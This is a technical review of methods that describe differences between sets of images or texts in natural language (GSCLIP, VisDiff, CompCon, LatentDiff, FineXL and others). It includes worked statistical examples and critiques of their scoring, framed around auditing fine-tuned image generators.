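In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) compared pairs of text collections. They gave the language model GPT-3 five samples from each collection and the unfinished sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", which the model might complete with "is more positive". Repeating this with different samples gave 60 candidate descriptions.

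A second model, the verifier, then received one text from each collection and answered yes or no to whether a phrase s was truer of the first text than of the second. The program ran each question twice, with the texts in both orders. If x₁ and x₀ are the two texts and V is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score is

½ · [V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1]

The phrase scores 1 if the answer is yes only when x₁ comes first, 0 if it is yes only when x₀ comes first, and ½ if both answers are the same. A verifier that always answers yes therefore gives every phrase ½. The program averaged each phrase's score over 400 random pairs of texts and ranked the phrases by that average.

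The researchers tested this on 54 pairs of image sets that people had already described. They counted a phrase as a match if it meant the same or nearly the same as a human description.

| System | Top phrase matches | Any of top five matches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie, no ranking | 3 of 54 | 4 of 54 (7%) |
| GPT-3 Curie with ranking | 11 | 17 (31%) |
| Fine-tuned Curie with ranking | 24 | 33 (61%) |
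| Fine-tuned Davinci (a larger GPT-3) with ranking | 32 | 41 (76%) |

Ranking alone raised the number of matches from 4 to 17, although the verifier had been fine-tuned for this task. Some descriptions were more accurate than the official ones. For example, several research groups had used one dataset to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The system correctly described its two classes as quotes from film reviews and plot summaries.

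The two-step design is still in use. *RadDiff* (2026) applies it to medical scans, and *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) applies it to traffic scenes. In the traffic study, a two-step version beat a one-step version on all six reported scores. The largest gap was 0.80 to 0.62.

### How GSCLIP builds its list of phrases

*GSCLIP* (Zhu, Liang and Zou, 2022) applied the approach to images, using only ready-made models and no further training. It aims to explain how two image datasets differ, for example the photographs used to train a classifier and those it later has to classify. The two sets share a known main object, such as cats, and GSCLIP describes what else differs between them. It takes its phrases from two sources.

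The rule-based generator puts the dataset's own labels into a template. For portraits labelled by sex and hair colour, the template "a photo of a … with …" produces phrases such as "a photo of a male with black hair". If the labels cover the real difference, the list is certain to contain a correct phrase.

The other generator uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It receives an opening such as "a photo of a cat that" and completes it in many ways, for example with "is indoor". GSCLIP keeps the most probable completions, which in the tests meant up to 3,700 for each main object. GPT-2 never receives the images, so its phrases reflect what people commonly write, regardless of what the two sets contain.

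### How GSCLIP scores a phrase

A component called the selector tests every phrase in four steps. Suppose set A contains five dog pictures from a fine-tuned model, set B contains five from its base model, and the phrase is "a photo of a dog with snow".

1. **Negate the phrase.** The selector pairs it with "a photo of a dog without snow".

2. **Embed everything.** CLIP turns both sentences and all the images into vectors. Let the vector for "with snow" be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the vector for "without snow" be (0.8, 0, 0.6).

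3. **Project each image.** The selector subtracts the second text vector from the first, which gives d = (0, 0.6, −0.6). This is the direction from "without snow" to "with snow". For each image vector e it computes |e · d|. An image at (0.79, 0.6, 0.1) scores |0.36 − 0.06| = 0.30.

4. **Compare the two sets with a t-test.** Let the scores be
   - set A: 0.30, 0.24, 0.36, 0.27, 0.33 (average 0.30)
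   - set B: 0.12, 0.06, 0.18, 0.09, 0.15 (average 0.12)

The t-test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

t = (0.30 − 0.12) / √(0.00225/5 + 0.00225/5) = 0.18 / 0.03 = 6

where 0.00225 is the variance of the scores within each set. With ten images, a t of 6 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0003. If the sets did not really differ in this score, a gap this large would occur about three times in 10,000. GSCLIP accepts phrases with a p-value below 0.05 and lists them from the lowest p-value upwards.

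Testing even a long list of phrases takes little compute because CLIP processes each image only once. Each additional phrase then takes two text embeddings and some multiplication.

### Three weaknesses in the scoring

The absolute value in step 3 discards the sign of the projection, which can cause errors in both directions. If the images in set A all project to about +0.2, towards "with snow", and those in set B to about −0.2, towards "without snow", the phrase separates the sets perfectly, but every image scores about 0.2 and the t-test shows no difference. A phrase can also pass when the average projection is the same in both sets, for example if half of set A projects to +0.3 and half to −0.3, while all of set B projects to 0.

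Taking the absolute value changes nothing when all the projections are positive, as in the worked example, but when they are all negative it reverses the order, so the set that fits the phrase better gets the lower score. A user who needs to know which model produces more snow therefore can't rely on the scores. Keeping the sign would solve all of these problems.

The negation in step 1 is also risky. *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that CLIP often misreads prompts containing "no", "not" or "without", partly because such captions are rare in its training data. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) used a CLIP model of the same size as GSCLIP's to search 25,000 photographs with 900 short queries, such as one for a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. The top result matched the whole query only about 45%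 of the time.

If CLIP gives "with snow" and "without snow" nearly the same vector, their difference is short and may reflect the word "without" more than the absence of snow. The t-test does not reveal this problem, because shrinking every projection by the same factor leaves t unchanged. It is safer to compare "a photo of a dog with snow" with "a photo of a dog". Zhu and colleagues also tried this and found that it worked about equally well, so the negation probably reduced accuracy only slightly in their tests.

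The third problem is the number of phrases. A threshold of 0.05 lets through one in twenty phrases that describe no real difference. If none of 3,700 candidates were true, about

3,700 × 0.05 = 185

would still pass on average. The actual number could vary widely, because similar phrases such as "with snow" and "on a snowy day" tend to pass or fail together. Since GSCLIP puts the lowest p-values first, the top of the list would look convincing even for two sets from the same model. The p-value of 0.0003 in the worked example is strong evidence for a phrase chosen in advance, but among 3,700 false candidates about one would do as well by chance.

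The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of phrases. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 / 3,700, or about 0.0000135, which limits the chance of any false phrase passing to at most 5%. The snow phrase would fail with five images per set. With twenty per set and the same averages and variance, t would rise to 12 and the phrase would pass easily.

### Results on MetaShift

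Zhu and colleagues tested GSCLIP on MetaShift, a collection of photographs that two of them had built earlier (Liang and Zou, 2022). It has 12,868 sets, averaging about 200 images each. Liang and Zou used existing labels of what each photograph contains to sort the photographs by main object and context, such as "cat with sink" or "dog with frisbee". A second version, MetaShift-Attributes, uses properties such as colour.

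For each version, the researchers drew 100 random pairs of sets with the same main object. In the first test, GSCLIP used only the rule-based phrases, an average of 66 per object for MetaShift and 14 for MetaShift-Attributes. A phrase counted as correct if it contained the label of either set. If one set showed cats on grass and the other showed cats near sinks, both "with grass" and "with sink" were correct, and GSCLIP did not have to identify which set each phrase described.

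This lenient rule makes guessing easier. If a list of k phrases contains two correct ones, the chance that at least one of them appears among x randomly chosen phrases is

1 − (k − x)(k − x − 1) / (k(k − 1))

The table compares GSCLIP's results with this chance, using the average list lengths.

| | Top phrase | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift (66 phrases), GSCLIP | 30% | 50% | 63% |
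| MetaShift, guessing | 3% | 9% | 15% |
| MetaShift-Attributes (14 phrases), GSCLIP | 34% | 57% | 71% |
| MetaShift-Attributes, guessing | 14% | 40% | 60% |

The highest score, 71%, is the least impressive, because picking five of 14 phrases at random would succeed about 60% of the time. With 100 pairs, its standard error is about 4.5 percentage points. The results for MetaShift itself are far above chance, but the top phrase was wrong for 70 of the 100 pairs.

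In the second test, the researchers added the GPT-2 phrases. The share of pairs with a correct top phrase fell from 30% to 28% on MetaShift and from 34% to 20% on MetaShift-Attributes. The share with a correct phrase in the top five fell from 63% to 46% and from 71% to 29%, respectively. Zhu and colleagues treat this drop as a success because GPT-2's phrases ranked above the rule-based ones. But a high rank shows only that a phrase had a low p-value. With thousands of extra candidates, false phrases would also push correct ones down, and the researchers did not check in this test whether the new phrases were true.

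When synonyms of the labels also counted, the top GPT-2 phrase was correct for 39% of MetaShift pairs and 25% of MetaShift-Attributes pairs, compared with 28% and 16% for phrases made from common Wikipedia words. Ranking a correct phrase first among thousands is much harder than ranking one first among 14, so these lower figures are better evidence that the selector works than the 71% is.

Dunlap and colleagues, who developed the later method VisDiff, criticise GSCLIP for choosing from a fixed bank of phrases and for producing poor descriptions. They also found significant noise in MetaShift. For instance, its sets can overlap, because a photograph of a cat in a bathroom may belong to both "cat with sink" and "cat with faucet". These errors can raise or lower the score. A label counts as correct even if it barely separates the two sets, while a true difference that nobody labelled, such as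 darker rooms, counts as wrong.

### Adapting GSCLIP to two image generators

Images from a generator have no labels to put into the rule-based templates, so an analyst has to supply the phrases, such as styles, colours, lighting conditions and common objects. The main object also changes from prompt to prompt, and the opening "a photo of" doesn't suit a model that draws cartoons. Wang and Gao ran GSCLIP on fine-tuned generators but don't explain how they handled these problems.

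One solution is to use the probe prompts as templates. For the prompt "a dog in a park" and the phrase "in watercolour", CLIP embeds "a dog in a park, in watercolour" and "a dog in a park", and the difference between the two vectors is dᵢ. If both models generated an image from prompt i with the same seed, the score for that prompt is

rᵢ = (e_tuned,i − e_base,i) · dᵢ

A positive score means that the phrase fits the fine-tuned model's image better, and a negative one means that it fits the base model's image better. The scores already compare matched images, so the analyst can test whether their average differs from zero:

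t = r̄ / (s / √n)

where r̄ is the average score, s its standard deviation and n the number of prompts. This keeps the direction of the change, avoids negation and removes much of the variation between prompts. The threshold still needs correcting for the number of phrases.

A fixed list lets anyone apply the same phrases to a hundred fine-tuned models and compare the results. They can also add a phrase such as "with a company logo" to test a specific suspicion. But GSCLIP can't report a change that no phrase on the list describes.

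*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation by replacing the phrases with thousands of visual features that a network has learned to detect in image embeddings. The sign of the average difference shows which set has more of each feature. Because this list is also finite, the method also searches for differences outside it. A classifier picks out the few images most typical of each set, a VLM captions them, and a language model summarises the captions. In a test where only about 5% of the images contained the difference, descriptions from the feature list alone had an average similarity of 0.55 to the correct label. VisDiff, which writes its candidate phrases from captions of randomly chosen images, scored 0.30.

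## Finding differences from captions: VisDiff

VisDiff (Dunlap and colleagues) generates new phrases for each comparison from captions of the images, so it does not need a fixed list like GSCLIP's. Its original components, including the captioner BLIP-2 and the language model GPT-4, date from 2023 and are now obsolete, but newer systems use the same design.

### How a run works

Let set A be the images from the fine-tuned model and set B those from the base model. VisDiff looks for descriptions that are true more often of A, in five steps:

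1. The program draws 20 random images from each set, and BLIP-2 writes a short caption for each one.
2. GPT-4 receives the 40 captions, labelled by set, and lists ten concepts that are more likely to be true of A.
3. The program repeats both steps twice with new random images, which gives up to 30 candidate descriptions.
4. CLIP scores every candidate on every image in both sets.
5. The program drops candidates whose scores do not differ significantly between the sets and ranks the rest.

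GPT-4 must write each candidate like a caption, with only one idea. For instance, its instructions change "more realistic images" to "realistic images" and "presence of baby animals" to "baby animals". The wording matters because CLIP compares a phrase with one image at a time, and "more realistic" makes sense only in comparison with something else.

Dunlap and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of rounds, but only slightly after the third. Giving GPT-4 more than 20 captions per set made the results worse, possibly because language models tend to overlook details in the middle of a long input.

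### Scoring a phrase by hand

Let v(x, y) be the cosine similarity between image x and phrase y. The simplest way to compare the sets is to subtract one average from the other:

s_y = (average of v(x, y) over A) − (average of v(x, y) over B)

With CLIP, VisDiff replaces this difference with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random image from A scores higher on the phrase than a random image from B, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that the phrase does not separate the sets at all, and 1 means that every image in A outscores every image in B.

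Suppose these are the scores for "vivid colours" on three images from each model:

| Prompt | Fine-tuned model (A) | Base model (B) |
|---|---|---|
| A beach at noon | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| A forest path | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| A cave | 0.24 | 0.20 |

There are 3 × 3 = 9 ways to pair an image from A with one from B:

- 0.31 is higher than all three scores in B, which makes 3 wins.
- 0.27 is also higher than all three, which makes 3 more.
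- 0.24 is higher than 0.22 and 0.20 but lower than 0.26, which makes 2.

The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

VisDiff also runs a t-test on the two sets of scores and discards phrases with a p-value of 0.05 or more. Here the averages differ by 0.047, with a standard error of 0.027, so t is about 1.7 and p about 0.16. VisDiff discards the phrase despite its high AUROC, because three images per set are too few. With 30 per set and the same averages and spread, t would be about 5.5 and the phrase would pass.

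If none of the 30 candidates were true, an average of 1.5 would still pass the test (30 × 0.05), compared with about 185 from GSCLIP's longest list. The average is probably higher for small sets, because GPT-4 derives the candidates from some of the images used in the test.

The AUROC measures how consistently the two sets differ, not how much they differ. If every image from the fine-tuned model were slightly more vivid than every image from the base model, the AUROC would be 1.

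### The benchmark and its results

To measure accuracy, Dunlap and colleagues built VisDiffBench, a collection of 187 pairs of image sets with a known main difference. For 150 of the pairs, GPT-4 wrote two short descriptions that differ in one respect, and the researchers collected the top 100 Bing image results for each. These pairs come in three levels of difficulty, with 50 pairs in each:

- **Easy:** dogs playing in a park and cats playing in a park
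- **Medium:** SUVs on a road and sedans on a road
- **Hard:** men wearing Rolex watches and men wearing Omega watches

The other 37 pairs mainly concern style or setting. They compare ordinary photographs with cartoons, origami or sketches of the same kinds of object, or with synthetic versions such as "at dusk" or "oil painting". Each of these sets has 500 images.

GPT-4 also marks the descriptions. A description gets 1 if it matches the known difference, 0.5 if it is too broad or too narrow, and 0 otherwise. The top-1 score is the mark for the highest-ranked description, and the top-5 score is the best mark among the first five, both averaged over all pairs. On a sample of 200 descriptions, GPT-4's marks had a correlation of 0.80 with the average marks of four people. Dunlap and colleagues found weaker correlations for two measures of shared wording, ROUGE-L (0.50) and BLEU-4 (0.14).

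VisDiff's top phrase scored 88% on the easy pairs, 75% on the medium pairs and 61% on the hard ones. The top-5 scores were 99%, 86% and 80%. These are good results for a task that people also find difficult. Three annotators per pair wrote down the differences they noticed, usually one or two, and the official answer matched one of theirs 76% of the time. VisDiff's top phrase averaged about 75% over all 187 pairs, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because VisDiff can earn half marks.

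The annotators also judged 96% of the official answers to be correct and 93% to be the best description of the difference. This is reassuring because GPT-4 wrote most of the pairs, proposed VisDiff's descriptions and graded them, which could have inflated the scores.

### Comparing three proposers and three rankers

VisDiff has a proposer, which suggests candidate differences, and a ranker, which scores them. Dunlap and colleagues compared three designs for each and chose captions for the proposer and CLIP for the ranker.

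One alternative to captions was to arrange the 40 sampled images in a single grid and have a VLM list the differences between the top and bottom halves. The other was to average the embeddings of the images in each sample, subtract one average from the other, and have BLIP-2's language model turn the result into words.

Both alternatives to CLIP judged whether an image contained the concept, yes or no. One used the VLM LLaVA-1.5 on the image itself, and the other used the language model Vicuna on a caption of the image.

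| Proposer | Ranker | Style pairs | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, GPT-4 (VisDiff) | CLIP | 78 / 96 | 88 / 99 | 75 / 86 | 61 / 80 |
| Image grid, GPT-4V | CLIP | 86 / 92 | 95 / 100 | 75 / 87 | 57 / 74 |
| Image grid, LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | 27 / 39 | 71 / 81 | 39 / 49 | 28 / 43 |
| Embedding difference, BLIP-2 | CLIP | 68 / 85 | 48 / 69 | 13 / 33 | 12 / 23 |
| Captions, GPT-4 | Yes or no from image | 78 / 88 | 78 / 99 | 58 / 80 | 38 / 62 |
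| Captions, GPT-4 | Yes or no from caption | 42 / 70 | 60 / 92 | 49 / 77 | 31 / 61 |

*Top-1 / top-5 scores on VisDiffBench, in per cent.*

VisDiff uses captions because they did best on the hard pairs and cost less than GPT-4V. The researchers argue that GPT-4's reasoning over text makes up for the loss of some visual information in captions, whereas no later step can recover the detail lost when 40 images are squeezed into one grid.

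Captions have only a small advantage over GPT-4V, however, and none on the style pairs, which are most like a typical fine-tuned model. On those pairs, GPT-4V's top phrase scored 86%, against 78% for captions. The gap is only about three of the 37 pairs, so it is weak evidence that images work better than captions, but it gives no reason to prefer captions for describing a change of style.

Subtracting embeddings also worked much better for differences in style than in content. The researchers explain that "clipart of an image" minus "an image" leaves "clipart", which makes sense as a description, while "cat" minus "dog" leaves nothing that can be put into words. Fine-tuning for a style is closer to the clipart case.

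CLIP's main advantage over the other rankers is that its scores are graded. Suppose both models produce colourful images, but the fine-tuned model's are more colourful. A yes-or-no ranker might answer yes for every image and report no difference, while CLIP's scores could still differ. Of the two yes-or-no rankers, the one that used images did better than the one that used captions, since a caption may leave out the concept being checked.

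CLIP also takes much less compute, because it processes each image only once. A yes-or-no ranker needs a separate question for each pair of candidate and image, which comes to 600,000 questions for 30 candidates and 20,000 images.

The ranking step improves the results. When Dunlap and colleagues removed it and kept GPT-4's own order, scores on the hard pairs fell from 61% to 54% for the top phrase and from 80% to 68% for the top five.

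LLaVA-1.5's captions average 391 characters, nearly ten times as long as BLIP-2's. Switching from BLIP-2 to LLaVA-1.5 lowered VisDiff's top-1 score from 61% to 51% on the hard pairs but raised it from 78% to 84% on the style pairs. More detailed captions may therefore be better for comparing image styles.

### When only some of the images differ

Nearly every image in a VisDiffBench set fits the set's description. Differences between a fine-tuned model's images and its base model's are rarely this consistent, because a change may affect only some images and the base model may already produce the same feature occasionally.

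Dunlap and colleagues tested this by swapping images between the two sets of each hard pair. They call the remaining separation "purity". At 100% purity no images are swapped, and at 0% half the images have changed places, so no difference remains. At 40% purity, 70% of the images in each set are its own and 30% come from the other set. VisDiff's top-1 score was still 49% at this level, compared with 63% in the same test without swaps.

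A short calculation helps explain why it held up so well. If a phrase has an AUROC of θ on the pure sets, its expected AUROC at purity p is

0.5 + p · (θ − 0.5)

At 40% purity, a phrase that scored 0.90 scores 0.66, and one that scored 0.70 scores 0.58. All scores move towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the order of the candidates changes only through random variation.

Rare changes are harder. Suppose a fraction f of the fine-tuned model's images contain a lighthouse and none of the base model's do. Even if CLIP recognised every lighthouse, those images would win all their comparisons, while the rest would win only half of theirs. The AUROC would be

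f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.5 + f/2

A lighthouse in 5% of images therefore gives an AUROC of at most 0.525. With 100 images per set, chance alone moves the AUROC by about ±0.04, so this change is indistinguishable from noise. With 10,000 per set, chance moves it by only about ±0.004, so 0.525 is strong evidence of a difference.

A phrase with a low AUROC can still describe a real difference. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* uses an updated version of VisDiff to compare images of pedestrians in Singapore and Boston. Phrases such as "people in construction zones" and "people wearing t-shirts" had AUROCs of only about 0.54 or 0.55, but annotations of the images or outside statistics, such as average temperatures, supported all of the top eight phrases.

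More images do not help if the proposer never suggests the right phrase. If 5% of images contain a lighthouse, a sample of 20 has one on average, and about a third of samples have none. When one does appear, GPT-4 has to pick out its caption from 40 as significant. Flora and colleagues found that VisDiff's results tended to get worse as the difference became rarer. On their test of rare differences, a version of GSCLIP with a fixed list of 20,000 words scored 0.47 for average similarity to the correct label, compared with 0.30 for VisDiff. If a change is rare and easy to name, a long list that CLIP checks on every image can work better than a short list based on a few captions.

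The traffic researchers also tested their updated version on sets diluted with unrelated images. Its accuracy stayed fairly stable until about half of each set was unrelated, then fell quickly. When only a tiny share of the images showed the difference, no method they tried described it reliably.

Their tests with swapped images showed a serious problem with leaving out the ranker. They gave a VLM 100 images from each set and had it list and rank the differences in one step. Even after they fully shuffled the images, so that no real difference remained, the top answer still matched the original difference in 35% of cases. In an audit, such an answer would be a false finding. The researchers suggest that the VLM could still pick out the two original groups within the mixed sets. VisDiff's accuracy in the equivalent test was close to zero, as it should be, because its ranker averages over each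 set and the two averages match.

### Errors in the ranking

VisDiff's ranker often ranks overly specific phrases too high. Given one set of images of flying birds and another of flying airplanes, it ranked "Images of seagulls in flight" above the more accurate "birds in flight". Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to a few outlier images with unusually high similarity to the specific phrase.

Outliers are probably not the whole explanation, since the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the highest score in the earlier example rose from 0.31 to 0.61, the difference between the averages would rise from 0.047 to 0.147, but the AUROC would still be 8/9. A more likely cause is that "in flight" also fits airplanes, while "seagulls" does not, so "seagulls" would separate the sets better even though many of the birds are not seagulls.

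A high AUROC therefore does not mean that a phrase is literally true of most images in A. If the top phrase for a fine-tuned model is "oil painting of a lighthouse at sunset", the real change may be just the oil-painting style. Scoring the parts separately ("oil painting", "lighthouse", "sunset") would help show which matters.

Small changes in wording can also change CLIP's scores considerably. Two phrases with the same meaning may rank far apart, so a small gap between two candidates means little. Averaging the scores of several paraphrases would make the ranking more stable. CLIP is also poor at judging position, so it often ranks correct phrases such as "a plant to the left of the couch" too low.

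Sometimes the ranker gives a high score to a phrase that doesn't describe the images. For two sets of bonsai trees in different shapes, GPT-4 proposed "Repetition of 'bonsai' in the caption", which ranked first with an AUROC of 0.74. The t-test cannot catch errors like this because it shows only that the scores differ between the sets. Someone still has to look at the images to find out whether the phrase explains the difference.

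### Finding what fine-tuning removed

VisDiff instructs GPT-4 to list only what is more likely in set A. If A contains the fine-tuned model's images, the output describes what fine-tuning added or made more common. For example, if fine-tuning on studio portraits made faces larger and crowds rarer, the run might return "close-up portrait" and "plain background", but would not return "crowded street".

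To find what has become rarer, the user has to swap the sets and run the proposer again. The second run can reuse CLIP's image embeddings, so it needs little computation beyond the extra captions and proposals. Swapping the sets turns an AUROC of θ into 1 − θ, so the user can pool the candidates from both runs and score them once, with A as the fine-tuned model. Phrases that score well above 0.5 describe what became more common, and those well below 0.5 describe what became rarer.

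Someone browsing a fine-tuned model's images can easily overlook features that are missing from them. An audit can also miss these features if it uses VisDiff only to find what is more common in the fine-tuned model's images than in the base model's.

### Keeping images from the same prompt together

The standard version of VisDiff treats the two sets as unrelated collections, but images from two generators come in pairs with the same prompt. When Dunlap and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion, they therefore changed the proposer to give GPT-4 the prompt along with captions of both images generated from it. GPT-4 could then separate what the prompt had specified from what a model had added.

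The AUROC still compares images across prompts. In the earlier example, this counted against the fine-tuned model because its cave (0.24) scored lower than the base model's beach (0.26). If each image is compared only with the one from the same prompt, the fine-tuned model's image scores higher in all three pairs, by 0.05, 0.05 and 0.04. A t-test on these differences gives t = 14 and a p-value of about 0.005, compared with 0.16 without pairing.

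In CompCon, a method they published in 2025, Dunlap and colleagues keep the images matched throughout. A VLM receives a grid for one prompt at a time, with one model's images in the top row and the other's in the bottom row, and lists features that are more common in the top row. CLIP then checks each feature on every prompt. If s₁ and s₂ are the CLIP scores for the two models' images, the feature counts for that prompt when

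s₁ > t and s₁ − s₂ > δ

The threshold t requires the feature to be visible in the first model's images, and δ requires it to be clearly stronger there than in the second model's. A feature's overall score is the share of prompts for which it meets both conditions.

The researchers tested CompCon on 60 known differences. They created these by giving a single model pairs of prompts, with only one prompt in each pair mentioning a feature such as neon colours. They then mixed in images from 200 prompts with no such difference. CompCon scored 0.60 for its top feature and 0.68 for its top five, while VisDiff scored 0.47 and 0.62. The researchers attribute VisDiff's lower scores mainly to captions that lack fine detail.

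However, CompCon uses fixed thresholds. With δ set to 0.05, "vivid colours" would not count for any of the three prompts in the example, although the shift is very consistent. The method is better suited to distinct additions, such as flames, than to a slight change in every image.

### Newer components and other methods

Captions no longer have a clear advantage. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* compares the three kinds of proposer again, using the newer VLM Qwen3-VL throughout and SigLIP 2, a newer counterpart of CLIP, as the ranker. On web images, the proposer that received the images directly scored 73% for its top phrase and 88% for its top five, compared with 70% and 83% for the caption-based proposer. The two were also about equal on driving images. The researchers attribute the image-based proposer's improvement to VLMs that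 accept many separate images, so the images no longer have to be combined into a grid. Subtracting embeddings was still far behind, at 33% and 45% on the web images.

How well the components suit the images can matter more than the overall design. *RadDiff* reports that VisDiff with general-purpose components scored 1.75% for its top phrase on 57 pairs of chest X-ray sets. Its list contained a correct description 29% of the time, counting partial matches as half. A captioner trained on X-rays raised that to 78%, but the top-phrase score reached only about 10% because the general CLIP model ranked the correct descriptions too low. Replacing CLIP with a version trained on X-rays raised the top-phrase score to 29% without improving the list. Further changes raised the top-phrase score to 47%, and the most effective was feeding the best candidates back to the proposer for another round.

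Images from a fine-tuned generator are usually much closer to CLIP's training data than X-rays are. But if the generator has an unusual style or subject, the correct description may be far down the list, and someone who reads only the top few phrases would miss it.

*ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2026) replaces the captions with a structured summary of each set. The program repeatedly takes ten random images, has a VLM answer a question about them, such as what colours a desert has, and turns the answers into a hypothesis about the whole set. It then uses WordNet, a database of word meanings, to find more general versions of the hypothesis, going from "gold" to "yellow" to "chromatic colour". Finally, it uses CLIP to test each version on all the images and keeps the most specific one that holds for at least 80% of them.

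Replacing the captions with these summaries, while leaving the rest of VisDiff unchanged, raised the top-1 scores on VisDiffBench from 88% to 90% on easy pairs, from 75% to 77% on medium pairs and from 61% to 66% on hard pairs. Each level has 50 pairs, so the largest gain amounts to two or three pairs. The 80% rule should reduce over-specific phrases, but it also excludes many real changes. If fine-tuning raised the share of images with snow from 20% to 60%, "snow" would not appear in either summary.

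LatentDiff, which compares learned visual features instead of captions, is faster than VisDiff and better at finding rare differences. In Flora and colleagues' test of rare differences, LatentDiff took 0.96 hours and VisDiff took 5.4 hours on equivalent hardware. Adding descriptions of the most typical images from each set raised LatentDiff's similarity score from 0.55 to 0.68. LatentDiff's advantage was smaller on VisDiff's benchmark, where almost all the images differ. Its feature list scored 0.82, 0.66 and 0.55 on the easy, medium and hard pairs, while VisDiff with the newer GPT-5-mini as its language model scored 0.70, 0.65 and 0.52.

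At the 2026 ICML conference, Bisht, Li and colleagues, in *CCDiff*, presented a method that finds differences without any language-model tokens. It first builds a shared pool of candidate concepts from a specialist vocabulary or a small captioning model, then filters the pool to get a separate list for each set. The comparison itself uses canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, a statistical method from long before deep learning. Given two tables of measurements, X and Y, CCA looks for weights a and b that make the weighted sums of their columns correlate as strongly as possible:

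ρ = corr(Xa, Yb)

Combinations with a high correlation ρ capture what the two tables have in common. CCDiff instead looks for combinations with a low correlation, which it treats as the differences between the image sets. A low correlation could also come from noise or from a concept that hardly appears in either set. The final score therefore balances low correlation against how representative the concept is of its own set.

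Bisht and colleagues report that CCDiff matches or exceeds earlier methods based on language models and runs more than twice as fast. They tested it on VisDiffBench, MetaShift and a collection of chest X-rays. The speed would help someone compare thousands of fine-tuned models with their bases. But CCDiff can only rank concepts already in its pool. With a fixed vocabulary, it misses concepts outside that vocabulary, as GSCLIP does, and with a captioning model, it depends on what the captions mention, as VisDiff does.

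## Scoring how much each aspect changed: FineXL

FineXL, which Wang and Gao introduced in November 2025, is designed to list each changed aspect separately and score how much it changed, as in "vivid 0.6, abstract 0.3". A ranking like VisDiff's does not show how much a model has changed, and a VLM's summary, such as "a modern artistic style", can merge several changes into one.

FineXL represents the overall change as a vector in CLIP's embedding space. It then calculates how much of each aspect's direction, such as "vivid" or "abstract", to add together to produce that vector. It needs no training, only the two generators, a VLM and a matched pair of image and text encoders.

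### From images to scores

Both models first generate an image for each of n probe prompts. CLIP's image encoder turns the images into vectors, and FineXL averages the differences between the matched pairs:

V_div = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ Enc_img(x_tuned,i) − Enc_img(x_base,i) ]

A VLM also receives each pair of images and lists the differences. FineXL prompts it to use single adjectives or simple phrases, so that each covers one aspect, and pools the answers from all pairs into one list of candidate concepts.

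Each candidate C then needs a concept vector, the direction in embedding space that stands for it. FineXL obtains this from text alone, by embedding every prompt with and without the concept, as in the adapted version of GSCLIP, and adding up the differences:

f(C) = Σᵢ [ Enc_text(tᵢ with C) − Enc_text(tᵢ) ]

The subtraction matters because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its space, a pattern that *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) calls the modality gap. Suppose every image vector contains a fixed offset m and every text vector a different offset m′. Comparing an image vector directly with a text vector would partly measure the gap between m and m′. Subtracting one image vector from another removes m, and subtracting one text vector from another removes m′.

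Many candidates mean nearly the same thing, such as "vivid" and "vibrant". FineXL goes through the list one concept at a time and adds up the new concept's cosine similarities with those it has already kept:

overlap(C) = Σⱼ cos( f(C), f(Cⱼ) )

It keeps the concept only if this sum is below a limit. Vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0, so a concept unrelated to the others should pass.

After each addition, FineXL looks for the weights that bring the combined concept vectors as close as possible to the shift:

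V_div ≈ w₁ · f(C₁) + w₂ · f(C₂) + … + w_N · f(C_N)

It stops once the remainder is shorter than a second limit, which Wang and Gao set to 20% of the length of V_div, and uses the weights as the scores.

### A worked example

Suppose the average shift is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the vector for "vivid" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "abstract" is (0, 1, 0). The two concept vectors are at right angles, so both pass the filter. The best weights are 0.6 for "vivid" and 0.3 for "abstract":

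0.6 · (1, 0, 0) + 0.3 · (0, 1, 0) = (0.6, 0.3, 0)

The remainder is (0, 0, 0.1), which has length 0.1. The whole shift has length √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) ≈ 0.68, so about 15% of it is unexplained. This is below the 20% limit, so FineXL stops. The unexplained part might be film grain, or something that CLIP's image encoder encodes but no short phrase describes.

Statisticians usually work with squared lengths, which make the same fit look better. Here the unexplained share would be 0.01 / 0.46, or about 2%. On this scale, FineXL's 20% limit would be 4%.

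### What a weight measures

If f(C) is an average over the prompts, a weight of 0.6 for "vivid" means that fine-tuning moved the images 0.6 times as far in that direction as adding the word "vivid" moves the text vectors. But Wang and Gao's algorithm, as written, averages the image shift and sums the concept vectors. With 100 prompts, the concept vectors would be 100 times longer, and the weight for "vivid" would drop from 0.6 to 0.006. Dividing f(C) by n, the number of prompts, removes this dependence.

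Weights for different concepts aren't directly comparable either, because some words move the text vectors further than others. If the vector for "grainy" has a length of 0.5, a weight of 0.8 contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the shift, which is less than the 0.6 from "vivid", even though "grainy" has the higher weight. Multiplying each weight by the length of its concept vector puts the weights on one scale.

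Changing the encoder also changes the scale. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026), which scores objects along directions between opposite adjectives, warns that equal scores from two different encoders, such as 0.2 from each, need not indicate equally strong effects. FineXL's scores are therefore most useful for comparing several fine-tuned versions of one base model using the same encoder, prompts and concepts.

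### Do words and images move in the same direction?

FineXL describes a shift between images using directions from text. This works only if making pictures more vivid moves image vectors in the same direction that adding "vivid" moves text vectors.

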